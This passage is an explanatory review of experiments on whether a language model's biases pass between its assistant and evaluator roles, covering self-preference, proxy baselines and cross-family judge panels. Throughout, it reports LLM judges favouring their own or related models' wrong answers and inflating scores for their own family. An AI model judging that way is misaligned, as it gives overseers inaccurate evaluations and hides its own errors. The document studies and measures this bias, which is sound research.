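# Experiments that test whether a language model's biases pass between its assistant and evaluator roles

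## What it means for a bias to pass between two roles of one model

A large language model (LLM) computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use this to answer users. Developers also use the same models to grade answers, for instance to score a benchmark, pick the better of two drafts for training, or review code before it is merged. A model is in the *assistant role* (some papers say generator role) when it writes answers or takes actions for a user. It is in the *evaluator role*, and is usually called a *judge*, when it scores, compares, reviews or monitors.

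The same model often serves as both assistant and evaluator. If training has left it with a habit of writing long answers, it may also give long answers higher marks when it grades. If it does, one habit may have produced the other, or both may have come from something else. This matters to anyone who uses a model to check its own work, because a bias present in both roles will go undetected.

Researchers began measuring a narrower version of the problem in 2023. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology for a judge's possible preference for its own answers. They compared the win rates that LLM judges and people gave to six models. GPT-4 favoured itself with a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 with a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. But the judges also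 favoured some other models, and because the data were limited and the differences small, the team did not conclude that the bias existed. They also noted that it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, a problem that has shaped most later work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) lists other reports from 2023, including tests by Koo and colleagues on question answering and by Liu and colleagues on summaries. The bias is now commonly called *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to rate its own model's text above other text.

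### One set of weights, two prompts

A model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its prompt. Moving from assistant to judge changes only the prompt. In the experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, one model summarises a news article, compares two summaries, or picks out which summary it wrote, depending on the instruction. They use "self" to mean only that the writer and the evaluator share weights, which implies nothing about whether the model has any notion of itself. In this sense, a model can prefer its own text without recognising it.

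The two roles can disagree even though they share weights. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) pairs a generator prompt such as "A poodle is a kind of" with a validator prompt such as "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?" and correlates the model's log-odds for an answer under the two prompts. In one of its examples, Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, is most likely to complete a sentence beginning "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit", yet it answers No to "Do you think olives are fruit?" So a bias in the assistant role gives some reason to look for the same bias in the judge, but it doesn't show that the judge has it.

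Judges work in a few standard formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks one or calls a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while single scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes. In ranking, the judge orders many answers at once. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, have each model rank its own outputs among those of every other model on 805 instructions, and measure self-preference by the average rank its own outputs get.

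Researchers often look past the verdict to the probabilities behind it. If the judge must reply "A" or "B", the score of A is

$$s_A = \frac{p(A)}{p(A)+p(B)}$$

so that a hesitant A counts for less than a firm one. For grades from one to five, Panickssery and colleagues average the five possible grades, weighted by the probability of each.

Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position, whether first or second, so experimenters show each pair in both orders (*position swapping*). The rule for combining the two verdicts varies. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins both times. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also counts a win if an answer wins in one order and ties in the other. Other papers average the judge's probabilities across the two orders. These rules produce different numbers of ties, which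 is one reason to be wary of comparing self-preference rates across papers.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. It adjusts the weights so that the outputs in the examples become more likely. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) requires fewer resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction. For a weight matrix *W*, the adapted model uses *W + BA*, where *B* and *A* are matrices whose shared inner dimension *r*, the rank, is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 32, the setting that St. Amand and colleagues use, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers, while full fine-tuning would train 16.8 million.

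An adapter's correction applies whatever the prompt, so an adapter trained only on answers to users stays active when the same model is used as a judge. It may therefore change the model's verdicts.

### Bias transfer as a difference between two trained copies

*Bias transfer*, as the term will be used from here on, is a change in a model's bias in one role caused by a change made to it in the other role. To measure it from assistant to judge, take a starting model and train two copies. The first copy learns from assistant-role data that carries the bias, for example answers that keep recommending one brand. The second goes through a *control fine-tune*, with training of the same size and form on material without the bias. Then prompt both copies as judges on a *fixed candidate pool*, a set of answers frozen before either training run. Write *B*<sub>J</sub>(*M*; *C*) for the bias of model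 *M* as a judge on pool *C*. The transfer is

$$T_{A\to J} = B_J(M_{\text{biased}};\,C) - B_J(M_{\text{control}};\,C)$$

In a hypothetical example, the pool contains pairs of equally good answers, and one answer in each pair recommends the brand. The model picks the brand answer 50% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the biased copy picks it 62% of the time and the control copy 57%. Fine-tuning of any kind therefore accounts for 7 points of the biased copy's 12-point increase. Subtracting the control copy's rate from the biased copy's gives a transfer of 5 points.

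The control is needed because harmless training also shifts preferences. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on neutral datasets changes a model's preference for a target entity, though much less than fine-tuning on biased ones. The copies all judge the same frozen pool of answers because, if each judged fresh answers of its own, a higher score might only mean that the answers had changed.

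The assistant-role training data must also contain no grading. If some of the examples are verdicts that praise the brand, the model learns the bias directly in its evaluator role, so the bias need not have passed from the assistant role.

The mirror image runs from judge to assistant:

$$T_{J\to A} = B_A(M_{\text{biased judge}};\,X) - B_A(M_{\text{control judge}};\,X)$$

Here *B*<sub>A</sub> is the bias in the model's replies to a fixed set of prompts *X*. The experimenter can intervene on the evaluator side by training the model to give biased verdicts, or by having a biased judge score the assistant's answers during training. Testing whether bias passes from evaluator to assistant requires letting the answers change, so the experimenter fixes the prompts and the measure of bias, such as a word count or an outside judge.

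Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of this contrast. They train a model under a judge that prefers one animal, and train a twin from the same initial weights on the same prompts under a judge that prefers another. They define a preference margin as the log-likelihood of the first animal's name minus that of the second, and measure half the difference between the two runs' changes in this margin. This compares two opposing biases, whereas the formula above compares a bias with no bias. The pairing matters a great deal in their setting because the movement common to both runs has a standard deviation 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the signal. Training results also vary with the random seed, so both formulas describe averages over many pairs of runs.

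### Three routes to a shared bias

The assistant-to-judge formula isolates the route through *shared weights*. Training on one kind of prompt changes weights that the model also uses for the other kind.

*Shared training data* can give both roles the same bias without either affecting the other. Text that contains many long answers and many comments praising long answers would teach a model both to write at length and to reward length. Common ancestry can likewise give separate models the same bias. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies the common practice of fine-tuning a student model on a stronger model's answers, then grading the student with that stronger model or a relative of it. The judge and the model that generated the data can be the same model (identity), one can be fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs (inheritance), or both can belong to the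 same family, as two sizes of GPT do. The paper calls it leakage when the related judge scores the student higher than an unrelated judge of comparable ability would.

The last route is *the judge's scores as a training signal*. Kim and Choi use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the student writes several answers to one prompt, the judge scores each, and the update makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. In their experiments, the student writes only invented syllables or numbers and never reads text from the judge, so any preference it picks up must have come through the scores. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) studies an even narrower signal, a binary label showing which answer the judge prefers.

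A shared bias looks much the same in a model's behavior whichever route produced it, so telling the routes apart requires an intervention. Routes can also combine, and a lab uses all of them when it fine-tunes a model on the model's own highly graded answers and then uses the resulting model as a judge.

### Why a judge might favour its own text anyway

Most of the literature starts from self-preference, but a judge can favour its own text for reasons largely unrelated to having written it.

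The simplest explanation for a model preferring its own text is that the text is better. A strong model should pick its own responses over those of weaker models. Chen and colleagues therefore use mathematics, factual questions and code, where an answer key or a test run shows which response is right. This lets them separate legitimate self-preference from *harmful self-preference*, which is how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is wrong and the other model's is right.

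Familiar wording is another candidate. *Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of *n* tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\,x)\right)$$

where *x* is the prompt and each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that judges reward low perplexity wherever they meet it, so that their own text benefits without any special treatment. They test this by grouping pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and comparing, within each group, how judges treat their own text and other models' text.

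Then there are questions too hard for the judge. A model that got a problem wrong may also be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one, and if it votes more or less at random, about half its votes will go to its own wrong answer. Those votes look like harmful self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this with a proxy: they replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If *s* is the probability of a vote for the first-named answer, *o*<sub>J</sub> the judge's own answer, *o*<sub>K</sub> the proxy and *o*<sub>R</sub> the competing answer, the quantity of interest is

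$$\Delta s = s(o_J, o_R) - s(o_K, o_R)$$

There is no "self" in the second term, so whatever favour remains in it must come from something else.

When judges give scores, a lenient judge can appear to prefer its own text. If it marks everything a point higher than people do, its scores for its own text will also be a point above the human scores, which looks like self-preference unless someone checks how it marks other text. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) fits a regression that gives each judge its own baseline and its own responsiveness to human ratings, then estimates one bonus for the judge's own text and another for text from related models (*family bias*). *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific agent tasks, takes the gap between a judge's score for itself and its scores for other models, then subtracts the same gap calculated from the other judges'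 scores. If a judge gives itself 8 and the other models 6, while the other judges give it 7 and the other models 6, its excess is one point.

Finally, a judge that sees which model wrote an answer may respond to that model's reputation. A label reading "Claude" could raise scores from every judge, including Claude. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tests the same eight judges on the same 200 medical questions with the names hidden and with the names shown. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that name no model, "your own selection" and "another language model", and pairs each label with each true source to separate reputation from the idea of self. The conversation can also imply authorship, as when a model reviews an action in its own previous turn. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026)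 examines this case.

### Self-preference is not yet transfer

A study that ruled out every one of these explanations would show that a model, as it stands, favours its own text because the text is its own. It would still not show transfer, because nobody would have changed one role and measured the effect on the other. The same training run may have produced both the writing style and the preference for it.

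Transfer can also occur without self-preference. Suppose training a model to write long answers also makes it reward long answers from anyone. The bias has transferred, but the judge may show no self-preference on a pool where every model writes at equal length. If training instead changes how the model writes but not how it judges, its self-preference could well rise or fall without any transfer, because its own answers are now different.

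Training a model on biased answers lowers the perplexity it assigns to such answers, and as a judge it may favour them because their wording is familiar. In a study of self-preference, this explanation competes with the idea that the judge favours itself, but in a transfer experiment the effect still counts as transfer, because familiar wording is one way the bias could have passed between the roles.

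| Design | What it varies | What it holds fixed | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind judging | Whether the prompt names the author | Questions, answers and judge | Reputation of a named model |
| Answers with a key | Which answer is correct | Question and judge | Better quality |
| Proxy answers | Whose wrong answer the judge sees | Question, competing answer and correctness | Uncertainty on hard items |
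| Crossed panel of judges | The judge | The answers | Severity, and quality as far as the other judges can assess it |
| Changed attribution | The claimed author | The text | Better quality and familiar wording; reputation too, if the label names no model |
| Fine-tuning the assistant, testing the judge | Bias in the assistant-role data | Candidate pool, size and form of training | Changes in the judged text; general effects of fine-tuning |
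| Biased judge scoring the assistant's training | The judge's bias | Starting weights, prompts and training recipe | Drift common to both training runs |
| Steering vector (a direction added to or removed from the model's internal activations) | Strength of that direction | Weights, prompt and text | Better quality of the judged text |

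## Blind judging of unmodified models

The simplest test for a shared bias doesn't change the model's weights. Experimenters give several models the same questions, then ask one of them to judge its own answer against another's without telling it which model wrote either. If it prefers its own answers more often than their quality justifies, this suggests that the same bias affects both its writing and its judging.

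Chen and colleagues show the judge a question and two answers, labeled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and ask it to reply with A, B, or T for a tie. They submit every pair twice, reversing the order the second time. When a reasoning model wrote one of the answers, they remove the long reasoning before its final reply, because the length might affect the judgment. The prompt gives no hint of who wrote each answer, but the style of one may still be familiar to the judge.

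The last step compares the verdicts with a standard that doesn't depend on the judge, such as an answer key. Helpfulness, truthfulness and translation tasks are open-ended and have no key, so Roytburg and colleagues use the majority vote of three other models. On these tasks, "biased" therefore means out of line with what those models prefer. The three models agreed with each other fairly well but far from perfectly, with a pairwise kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.60 and 0.68.

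### Deserved and undeserved votes

Chen and colleagues tested eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven competitors, which ranged from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Fixing the competitors matters because a judge compared only with weak models should choose its own answers more often. The questions came from MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), MMLU (a sample of 1,000 multiple-choice questions of fact) and MBPP+ (short Python tasks).

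To separate good reasons from bad ones, they kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, and calculated two rates:

$$\text{legitimate share} = \frac{\text{votes for own answer when it is right}}{\text{all votes for own answer}}$$

$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{votes for own answer when it is wrong}}{\text{all pairs in which own answer is wrong}}$$

The legitimate share and the harmful rate have different denominators, so both can be high at once. Suppose a judge and its rivals disagree on 100 questions, and the judge is right on 90 of them. It votes for its own answer on 88 of those 90, and on 8 of the 10 it got wrong. Its legitimate share is then 88 of its 96 votes for itself, or 92%, and its harmful rate is 8 of 10, or 80%.

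Roytburg and colleagues give a formula that connects these rates to a judge's overall inflation of itself. If *a* is the share of pairs the judge deserves to win, *h* its harmful rate and *l* the rate at which it picks its own answer when that answer is right, then

$$\text{overrating} = (1-a)\,h - a\,(1-l)$$

In the example, this comes to 8 points of unearned wins minus 2 points of missed wins, or 6 points. A judge that is rarely wrong can therefore have a high harmful rate and still produce an only slightly inaccurate ranking.

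The strong models that Chen and colleagues tested behaved much like this invented judge. Models that did better at a task also chose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.80 on MATH500, 0.82 on MMLU and 0.77 on MBPP+, and the stronger models were mostly right to do so. When Qwen2.5-72B, the best performer, preferred its own answer, the preference was legitimate in 97% of cases on MATH500, 84% on MMLU and 85% on MBPP+. For Llama-3.2-3B, one of the two smallest judges, the figures were 52%, 33% and 53%.

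But when Qwen2.5-72B got a question wrong and its rival got it right, it still voted for its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500, 73% on MMLU and 63% on MBPP+. Chen and colleagues found that this rate tended to be higher for models with higher task accuracy, most clearly on MATH500 and MMLU, and interpreted this as overconfidence that grows with ability.

The trend on MATH500 comes largely from the Qwen family. Harmful rates rise through the larger Qwen models, from 57% at 7 billion parameters to 86% at 72 billion, but Llama-3.3-70B has a rate of 34%, close to the 33% of Llama-3.2-3B. The 86% figure is also based on few cases, because Qwen2.5-72B gets few problems wrong. Chen and colleagues weight the seven competitors equally in their average, so a competitor that beat Qwen2.5-72B on a handful of problems counts as much as GPT-4o, which beat it on more.

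They then let the judges reason before giving a verdict. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B's harmful rate fell from 57% to 19% with a short chain of reasoning. The fall was smaller on MMLU, where Llama-3.3-70B went from 73% to 69%. Judges built for long reasoning had even lower rates. On MBPP+, the rate was 50% for Qwen2.5-32B answering at once, 30% with a short chain, and 5% for a version of the model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. The R1 version also has different weights and judges a different set of its own answers, so comparing it with the original model doesn't isolate the effect of more reasoning.

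### How much is left after allowing for hard questions

Some harmful votes may be guesses on questions too hard for the judge. To account for this, Roytburg and colleagues use their proxy answers as a baseline. These are other models' answers that lost to the same competitor on the same question, averaged when several qualify. They then use a paired *t*-test to check whether the judge's extra support for its own losing answers is reliably above zero.

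They reran four earlier studies this way, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. In the version published at the ICML conference in 2026, 51% of the earlier findings remain statistically significant. Each finding covers one judge on one dataset, and 28 of the 54 in the main results table have a *p*-value below 0.05. The effects that remain significant are usually much smaller than the original ones. On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeds the baseline.

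| Judge and task | Losing answers tested | Average probability of a vote for own losing answer | Excess over proxies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 20 | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH500 | 50 | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 50 | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 58 | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 210 | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions) | 324 | 43.5% | +22.9 |
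| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 59 | 49.2% | −17.8 |

Qwen2.5-72B's 54% on MATH500 is well below the 86% that Chen and colleagues reported for the same judge and benchmark. Part of the difference probably comes from the scoring, since Roytburg and colleagues average the judge's probabilities while Chen and colleagues count wins.

Seven of the eleven judges show a significant excess on MMLU, including every Qwen model, but only two do on MATH500. These results partly support the claim that larger models favour themselves more, mainly for Qwen. However, the judges that looked most biased before the correction are often not the most biased after it.

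The method requires the proxy models' answers to be about as bad as the judge's answers they replace, which is hard to guarantee. On news summaries, GPT-4 supported other models' losing summaries much more than its own, which looks like the reverse of self-preference. But its proxies were Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer than GPT-4, and their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's, since two summaries can both lose to a third even when one is clearly better than the other. Roytburg and colleagues checked the matching only for whole models, and found that the win rates of judges and their proxies correlate at 0.85. They acknowledge that individual answers may still be mismatched, especially on subjective tasks.

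The subtraction can also remove too much or too little. If the proxy made the same mistake as the judge, a judge that votes for whichever answer it considers correct will support both responses, and the subtraction cancels this effect. If the proxy made a different mistake, the effect stays in the excess and looks like favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the three verifiable benchmarks using only proxies that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so that only the reasoning differed. The excess was zero or negative for eight judges but remained sizeable for Llama-3.3-70B (13 points), Qwen2.5-32B (12) and Qwen2.5-72B (8). So agreement about the final answer can't fully explain the excess in these three.

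Under this baseline, the benefit of reasoning before judging is less clear. With a chain of reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B's excess on MMLU was 10 points instead of 23, but Qwen2.5-7B's on MATH500 was 19 points instead of 9. The two conditions used very different numbers of losing answers (148 and 29 for the Qwen judge), so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests another explanation for the result from Chen and colleagues. Reasoning may make a judge better at spotting wrong answers in general, including its own, without making it fairer to rivals.

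### Disguising the author by rewording

Removing the names leaves the style in place, so Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried disguising the style too. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Each model picked an option and gave a short reason. Five models then judged pairs of these answers. Mahbub and Feng kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and dropped every verdict that changed when the answers were shown in the other order.

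The stronger judges overrated their own answers. DeepSeek-V3 picked itself as the winner in 73% of its contests, when it should have won 66%. In a separate prompt, Mahbub and Feng asked each judge which answer it had written. On questions where the judge was wrong, the answer it identified as its own correlated at 0.63 with the answer it preferred.

They then had another model, Llama-3.3-70B, replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. This made judges less likely to identify the answer as their own and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. Later tests on four more judges measured how often they correctly chose the rival's answer when their own answers were wrong. The rate rose from 27% to 34% for Mistral-Small-24B, and by about three percentage points each for Kimi-K2, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.5-Air.

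To check whether the swaps had made the answers worse, Mahbub and Feng had each judge compare answers written by two other models and edited in the same way. The edits affected its verdicts much less. They also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after the edit, with five people rating each, and the raters detected no difference in quality.

So the wording of a judge's own answer affects its verdict, but it is less clear whether this happens through self-recognition. Mistral-Small-24B improved the most of the four extra judges, yet it identified its own answers only 8% of the time before the edit and 7% after. In a follow-up on code, Mahbub and Feng restyled Llama-3.3-70B's wrong solutions without changing how the code behaved. When Llama judged these against correct solutions by GPT-3.5-Turbo, its accuracy rose from 23% to 55%, while its rate of recognising itself stayed at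 about 14%. The number of cases was small, but both results would make sense if judges favoured familiar wording without recognising it as their own.

Mahbub and Feng then tried a stronger disguise by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. Both self-recognition and harmful self-preference went up, though the preference should have shrunk further if style were all that mattered.

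Their explanation is that the judge still has an opinion about the question, and once the two answers are written alike and differ only in which option they defend, it votes for the one it agrees with. The recognition question also changes meaning, because the judge has now worded both answers, so picking "its own" means picking the one that defends its original choice.

Another explanation is that the paraphrase weakened the rival's case. A model that disagrees with an argument may restate it badly, and the human raters had checked only the synonym swaps. Having a neutral model rewrite both answers would help. Mahbub and Feng also tested style against opinion by attaching the judge's reasoning to the rival's option and the rival's reasoning to the judge's option. The three stronger judges became more willing to choose the rival's correct option when it came with their own reasoning, so for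 them style, or something that goes with it, could outweigh the original opinion. The two weaker judges became less willing.

Paraphrasing can hide an answer's style from a judge, but not its claims, which the judge must assess. Light edits can also lower a judge's accuracy. When Mahbub and Feng included the cases where the judge's own answer had been right, two-word swaps raised overall accuracy for six of nine judges but lowered it by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, one of the judges with the clearest harmful self-preference.

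Roytburg and colleagues reran the unedited version of this task with three judges. Llama-4-Scout still had an excess of 6.5 points over its proxies, across more than 2,000 losing answers. The excess was negative for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which fits Mahbub and Feng's finding that the weaker models do not show harmful self-preference.

### A test that found no self-preference

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, asked whether a model resists a correction to its own draft. They used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing entirely in capitals or including a given word. They collected drafts that broke an instruction and, for each, generated one small edit that the official checker confirmed as a fix. Two models then decided whether to accept the edit: the one that had written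 the draft, still in the same conversation, and one from a different family that was seeing the draft for the first time.

The conversation shows each author model that it wrote the draft, so this judging isn't blind. If anything, that should make self-preference easier to find. Yet across 85 drafts by four mid-tier models, the author models rejected 15.3% of the valid fixes and fresh models rejected 20.4%, a gap of −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). In an earlier round with 27 drafts, the gap was exactly zero. Of the 39 reasons the author models stated for rejecting a fix, 38 cited a flaw in the edit, such as a broken rhyme scheme, and one was a plain preference for the original.

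The null result is weaker than its interval suggests, because a strict comparison model can hide an author model's reluctance to accept fixes. All four author models rejected between 14% and 18% of fixes, while the fresh models rejected between 9% and 44%, depending on whose drafts they were judging. The gap for Llama-3.3-70B's drafts was −28 points, almost entirely because the fresh models rejected so many fixes. Guey and Bougault suggest having every other model family judge each draft, and they say only that effects below about 13 points remain possible.

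### Why the results differ

The task probably accounts for much of the disagreement. In pairwise judging, the rival's text is in a different style from the judge's own. In the revision test, both versions are almost entirely the author's own writing, with a few words changed, so a preference for familiar wording can have little effect. The model's beliefs also matter less in the revision test. A model that got a mathematics problem wrong may well still believe its answer when it judges, whereas a model that forgot to write in capitals can recognize the mistake once someone points it out. If shared belief is as important as Mahbub and Feng think, self-preference should be weak on tasks like the revision test.

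The studies also make different comparisons. Chen and colleagues report how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer, with no baseline for difficulty. Roytburg and colleagues compare the same judge's decisions on different texts, which cancels out the judge's general uncertainty but relies on well-matched proxies. Guey and Bougault avoid the matching problem by having different models judge the same text, but some models are stricter than others, and those differences can be as large as the effect they were looking for.

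Model size may also matter. The excess over proxies tends to be largest in bigger models, and Guey and Bougault deliberately chose mid-tier models that would still break IFEval's instructions. But Llama-3.3-70B, which appears in both sets of experiments, had an excess of 23 points on MMLU and a slightly negative one on MATH500, and it rejected fixes to its own drafts at the same rate as the other authors. A model can evidently show self-preference on one task and none on another, so giving it one self-preference score makes little sense.

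None of these experiments modified a model. The synonym swaps come closest to an intervention, and they show that wording affects verdicts, but they change only the text. Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point excess on MATH500 is therefore an association between who wrote a solution and how the model judges it. Blind judging would produce the same excess whether or not one role had influenced the other.

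## Crossed comparisons and panels of judges from different model families

Roytburg and colleagues kept the judge fixed and varied the answers it saw. A crossed comparison varies the judge as well. Several models answer the same questions, every model scores every answer, and the scores fill a table with one row per judge and one column per writer. Each judge's scores for its own text are on the diagonal. If those scores are high because the text is good, the other judges should score that text highly too.

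### Separating quality, severity and favouritism

The simplest way to read such a table is to treat each score as a sum of three parts. When judge *j* scores text by model *m*,

$$S_{jm} = q_m + s_j + f_j\,\mathbf{1}[m \text{ is in } j\text{'s family}]$$

Here *q* is the quality of the text, and *s* is the judge's severity, which is scored so that lenient judges have higher values. The judge adds *f*, the own-family surplus, only to text written by itself or another model in its family.

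An invented example has two writers, A and B, and three judges. Judge C comes from a third model family and wrote none of the text.

| Judge | Score for A's text | Score for B's text | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.3 |

A judge's severity raises or lowers both of its scores equally, so it drops out of A's lead. For judge A, the lead is the true quality gap plus A's surplus. For judge B, it is the quality gap minus B's surplus. Subtracting one from the other gives

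$$f_A + f_B = 1.0 - 0.4 = 0.6$$

With just these two judges, we can determine only the sum. The whole surplus belongs to A if A's text is really 0.4 points better, and to B if it is 1.0 points better.

If judge C is neutral between A and B, its scores show a quality gap of 0.3. A's surplus is then 0.7 and B's is −0.1, which means B slightly underrates its own text.

But C may not be neutral, since its developer could have trained it on B's answers, as in the preference leakage described earlier. If C favours B's text by 0.2 points, the true quality gap is 0.5, A's surplus falls to 0.5, and B's rises to +0.1. The sum stays at 0.6 regardless, but its split between A and B depends entirely on C's judgments. Using several outside judges helps if their biases differ in direction.

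"Quality" in this model also includes any preference that all the judges share. If every judge scores long answers higher, a long-winded model gets a high *q*, and the bias can't be detected from the table.

### A 6 by 6 table of Claude, GPT and Gemini models

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models can tell a test from real use. Six models supplied transcripts of real conversations, mostly with coding agents, and all six judges read about 50 transcripts from each model. The judges answered two questions about whether each conversation looked like an evaluation, and the score is the share of answers in which they said it did.

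Judges gave transcripts from their own family an average test-likeness score of 0.498 and those from other families 0.521, a difference of only 0.023. Scores varied more with which model wrote the transcript. Every judge, including the GPT and Gemini judges, found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like, with an average of 0.410, against 0.527 for the GPT models' and 0.603 for the Gemini models'. With only Claude judges in the panel, this result might have looked like a tendency to find their own family's writing unusually natural.

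In an analysis of variance, the writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, the judge's identity 27.08%, and the pairing of judge and writer 3.21%, with the rest unexplained. If judges favored writers from their own model family, the effect would show up mainly in the pairing, so it can't have been large here.

However, the score measures how likely a judge thinks a transcript is to be a test, not how good the transcript is. The small gap is therefore weak evidence about self-preference in grading, because a judge could give its own family's transcripts better marks without finding them more natural than others.

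The writers had also served different users with different tasks, so a writer's scores could reflect the tasks instead of the writing. To check this, Li and colleagues cut each conversation down to the user's first message and showed it with either the original model's reply or a reply written by the judge. With the original replies, Opus 4.5's conversations looked least like tests (0.569, against 0.717 for GPT-5.4's). With the judges' replies, the conversations built from Opus 4.5's tasks looked most like tests (0.488, against 0.406 for GPT-5.4's). So Opus 4.5's low score with the original replies came from its writing, which outweighed the effect of its tasks. But scores fell for all six sets of tasks when judges saw their own replies, and this may be partly due to how judges see their own text. A simpler way to control for tasks is to give every writer the same questions.

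### Adding human ratings

Spiliopoulou and colleagues did this with nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families. Each model answered 596 prompts and scored all the answers on six qualities, such as helpfulness and faithfulness. Three trained people also rated every answer on every quality. Leaving out the indices for prompt and quality, their regression is

$$\tilde S_{jm} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S_m + \gamma_j\,[m=j] + \lambda_{F(j)}\,[m\text{ is a relative of }j] + \eta + \varepsilon$$

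The average human score *S*<sub>m</sub> stands in for unknown quality. The term δ is the judge's severity, and β is how strongly its scores follow the human ones. Including β improves on the simple sum because a judge that squeezes its scores into a narrow range will show smaller gaps between any two writers. The term γ is the bonus for the judge's own text, λ is the bonus for its relatives' text, and η adjusts for which aspect of the text is being scored.

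The two GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own text a bonus that the human scores didn't justify. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet gave themselves almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked itself down, especially on faithfulness. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bonuses were small, around 0.02 when most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about as much, so a bonus of this size could reverse their ranking.

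These estimates assume that the human scores measure quality well. Agreement among the raters, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28, partly because most answers got similar high marks. If the human scores miss some real differences in quality, strong models will seem to overrate themselves and weak ones to underrate themselves. That fits the results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B, but not the bonus that the older GPT-3.5 Turbo gave itself.

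In one check, they replaced the human scores with the average scores from one family of models, removed that family's own answers and verdicts from the data, and estimated the bonuses for the remaining families. The family that supplied the scores then serves the same purpose as judge C in the example. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own answers, and both families still favoured answers from other models in the same family. Adding the length of each answer to the regression hardly changed the results.

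### Subtracting other judges' preferences

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. People and twelve LLM judges chose the better answer in each pair on five criteria, and the LLM judges saw each pair in both orders. For each judge and each related writer, the team measured how much more often the judge preferred that writer than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six control judges from the DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and Phi series.

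When all judges see the same pairs, the human figure cancels out of the surplus, which then measures how far a judge departs from the controls. Suppose people prefer GPT-4's answers 45% of the time, a GPT judge 60%, and the controls 49%. The judge's excess over people is 15 points and the controls' excess is 4, so the surplus is 11, the same as 60 minus 49. In the actual data, the human figure cancels only approximately, because the team dropped pairs where a judge gave no valid verdict.

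Nine of the twelve combinations of judge and related writer had a surplus between 5.2 and 11.0 points. The surplus was largest for overall quality (5.7 points on average) and naturalness (5.3), and smallest for safety (1.7).

| Judge | Related writer | Surplus (points) | Length of the writer's answers compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 (English) | +11.0 | Shortest |
| GPT-4o-mini | Itself (other languages) | +10.0 | Longest |
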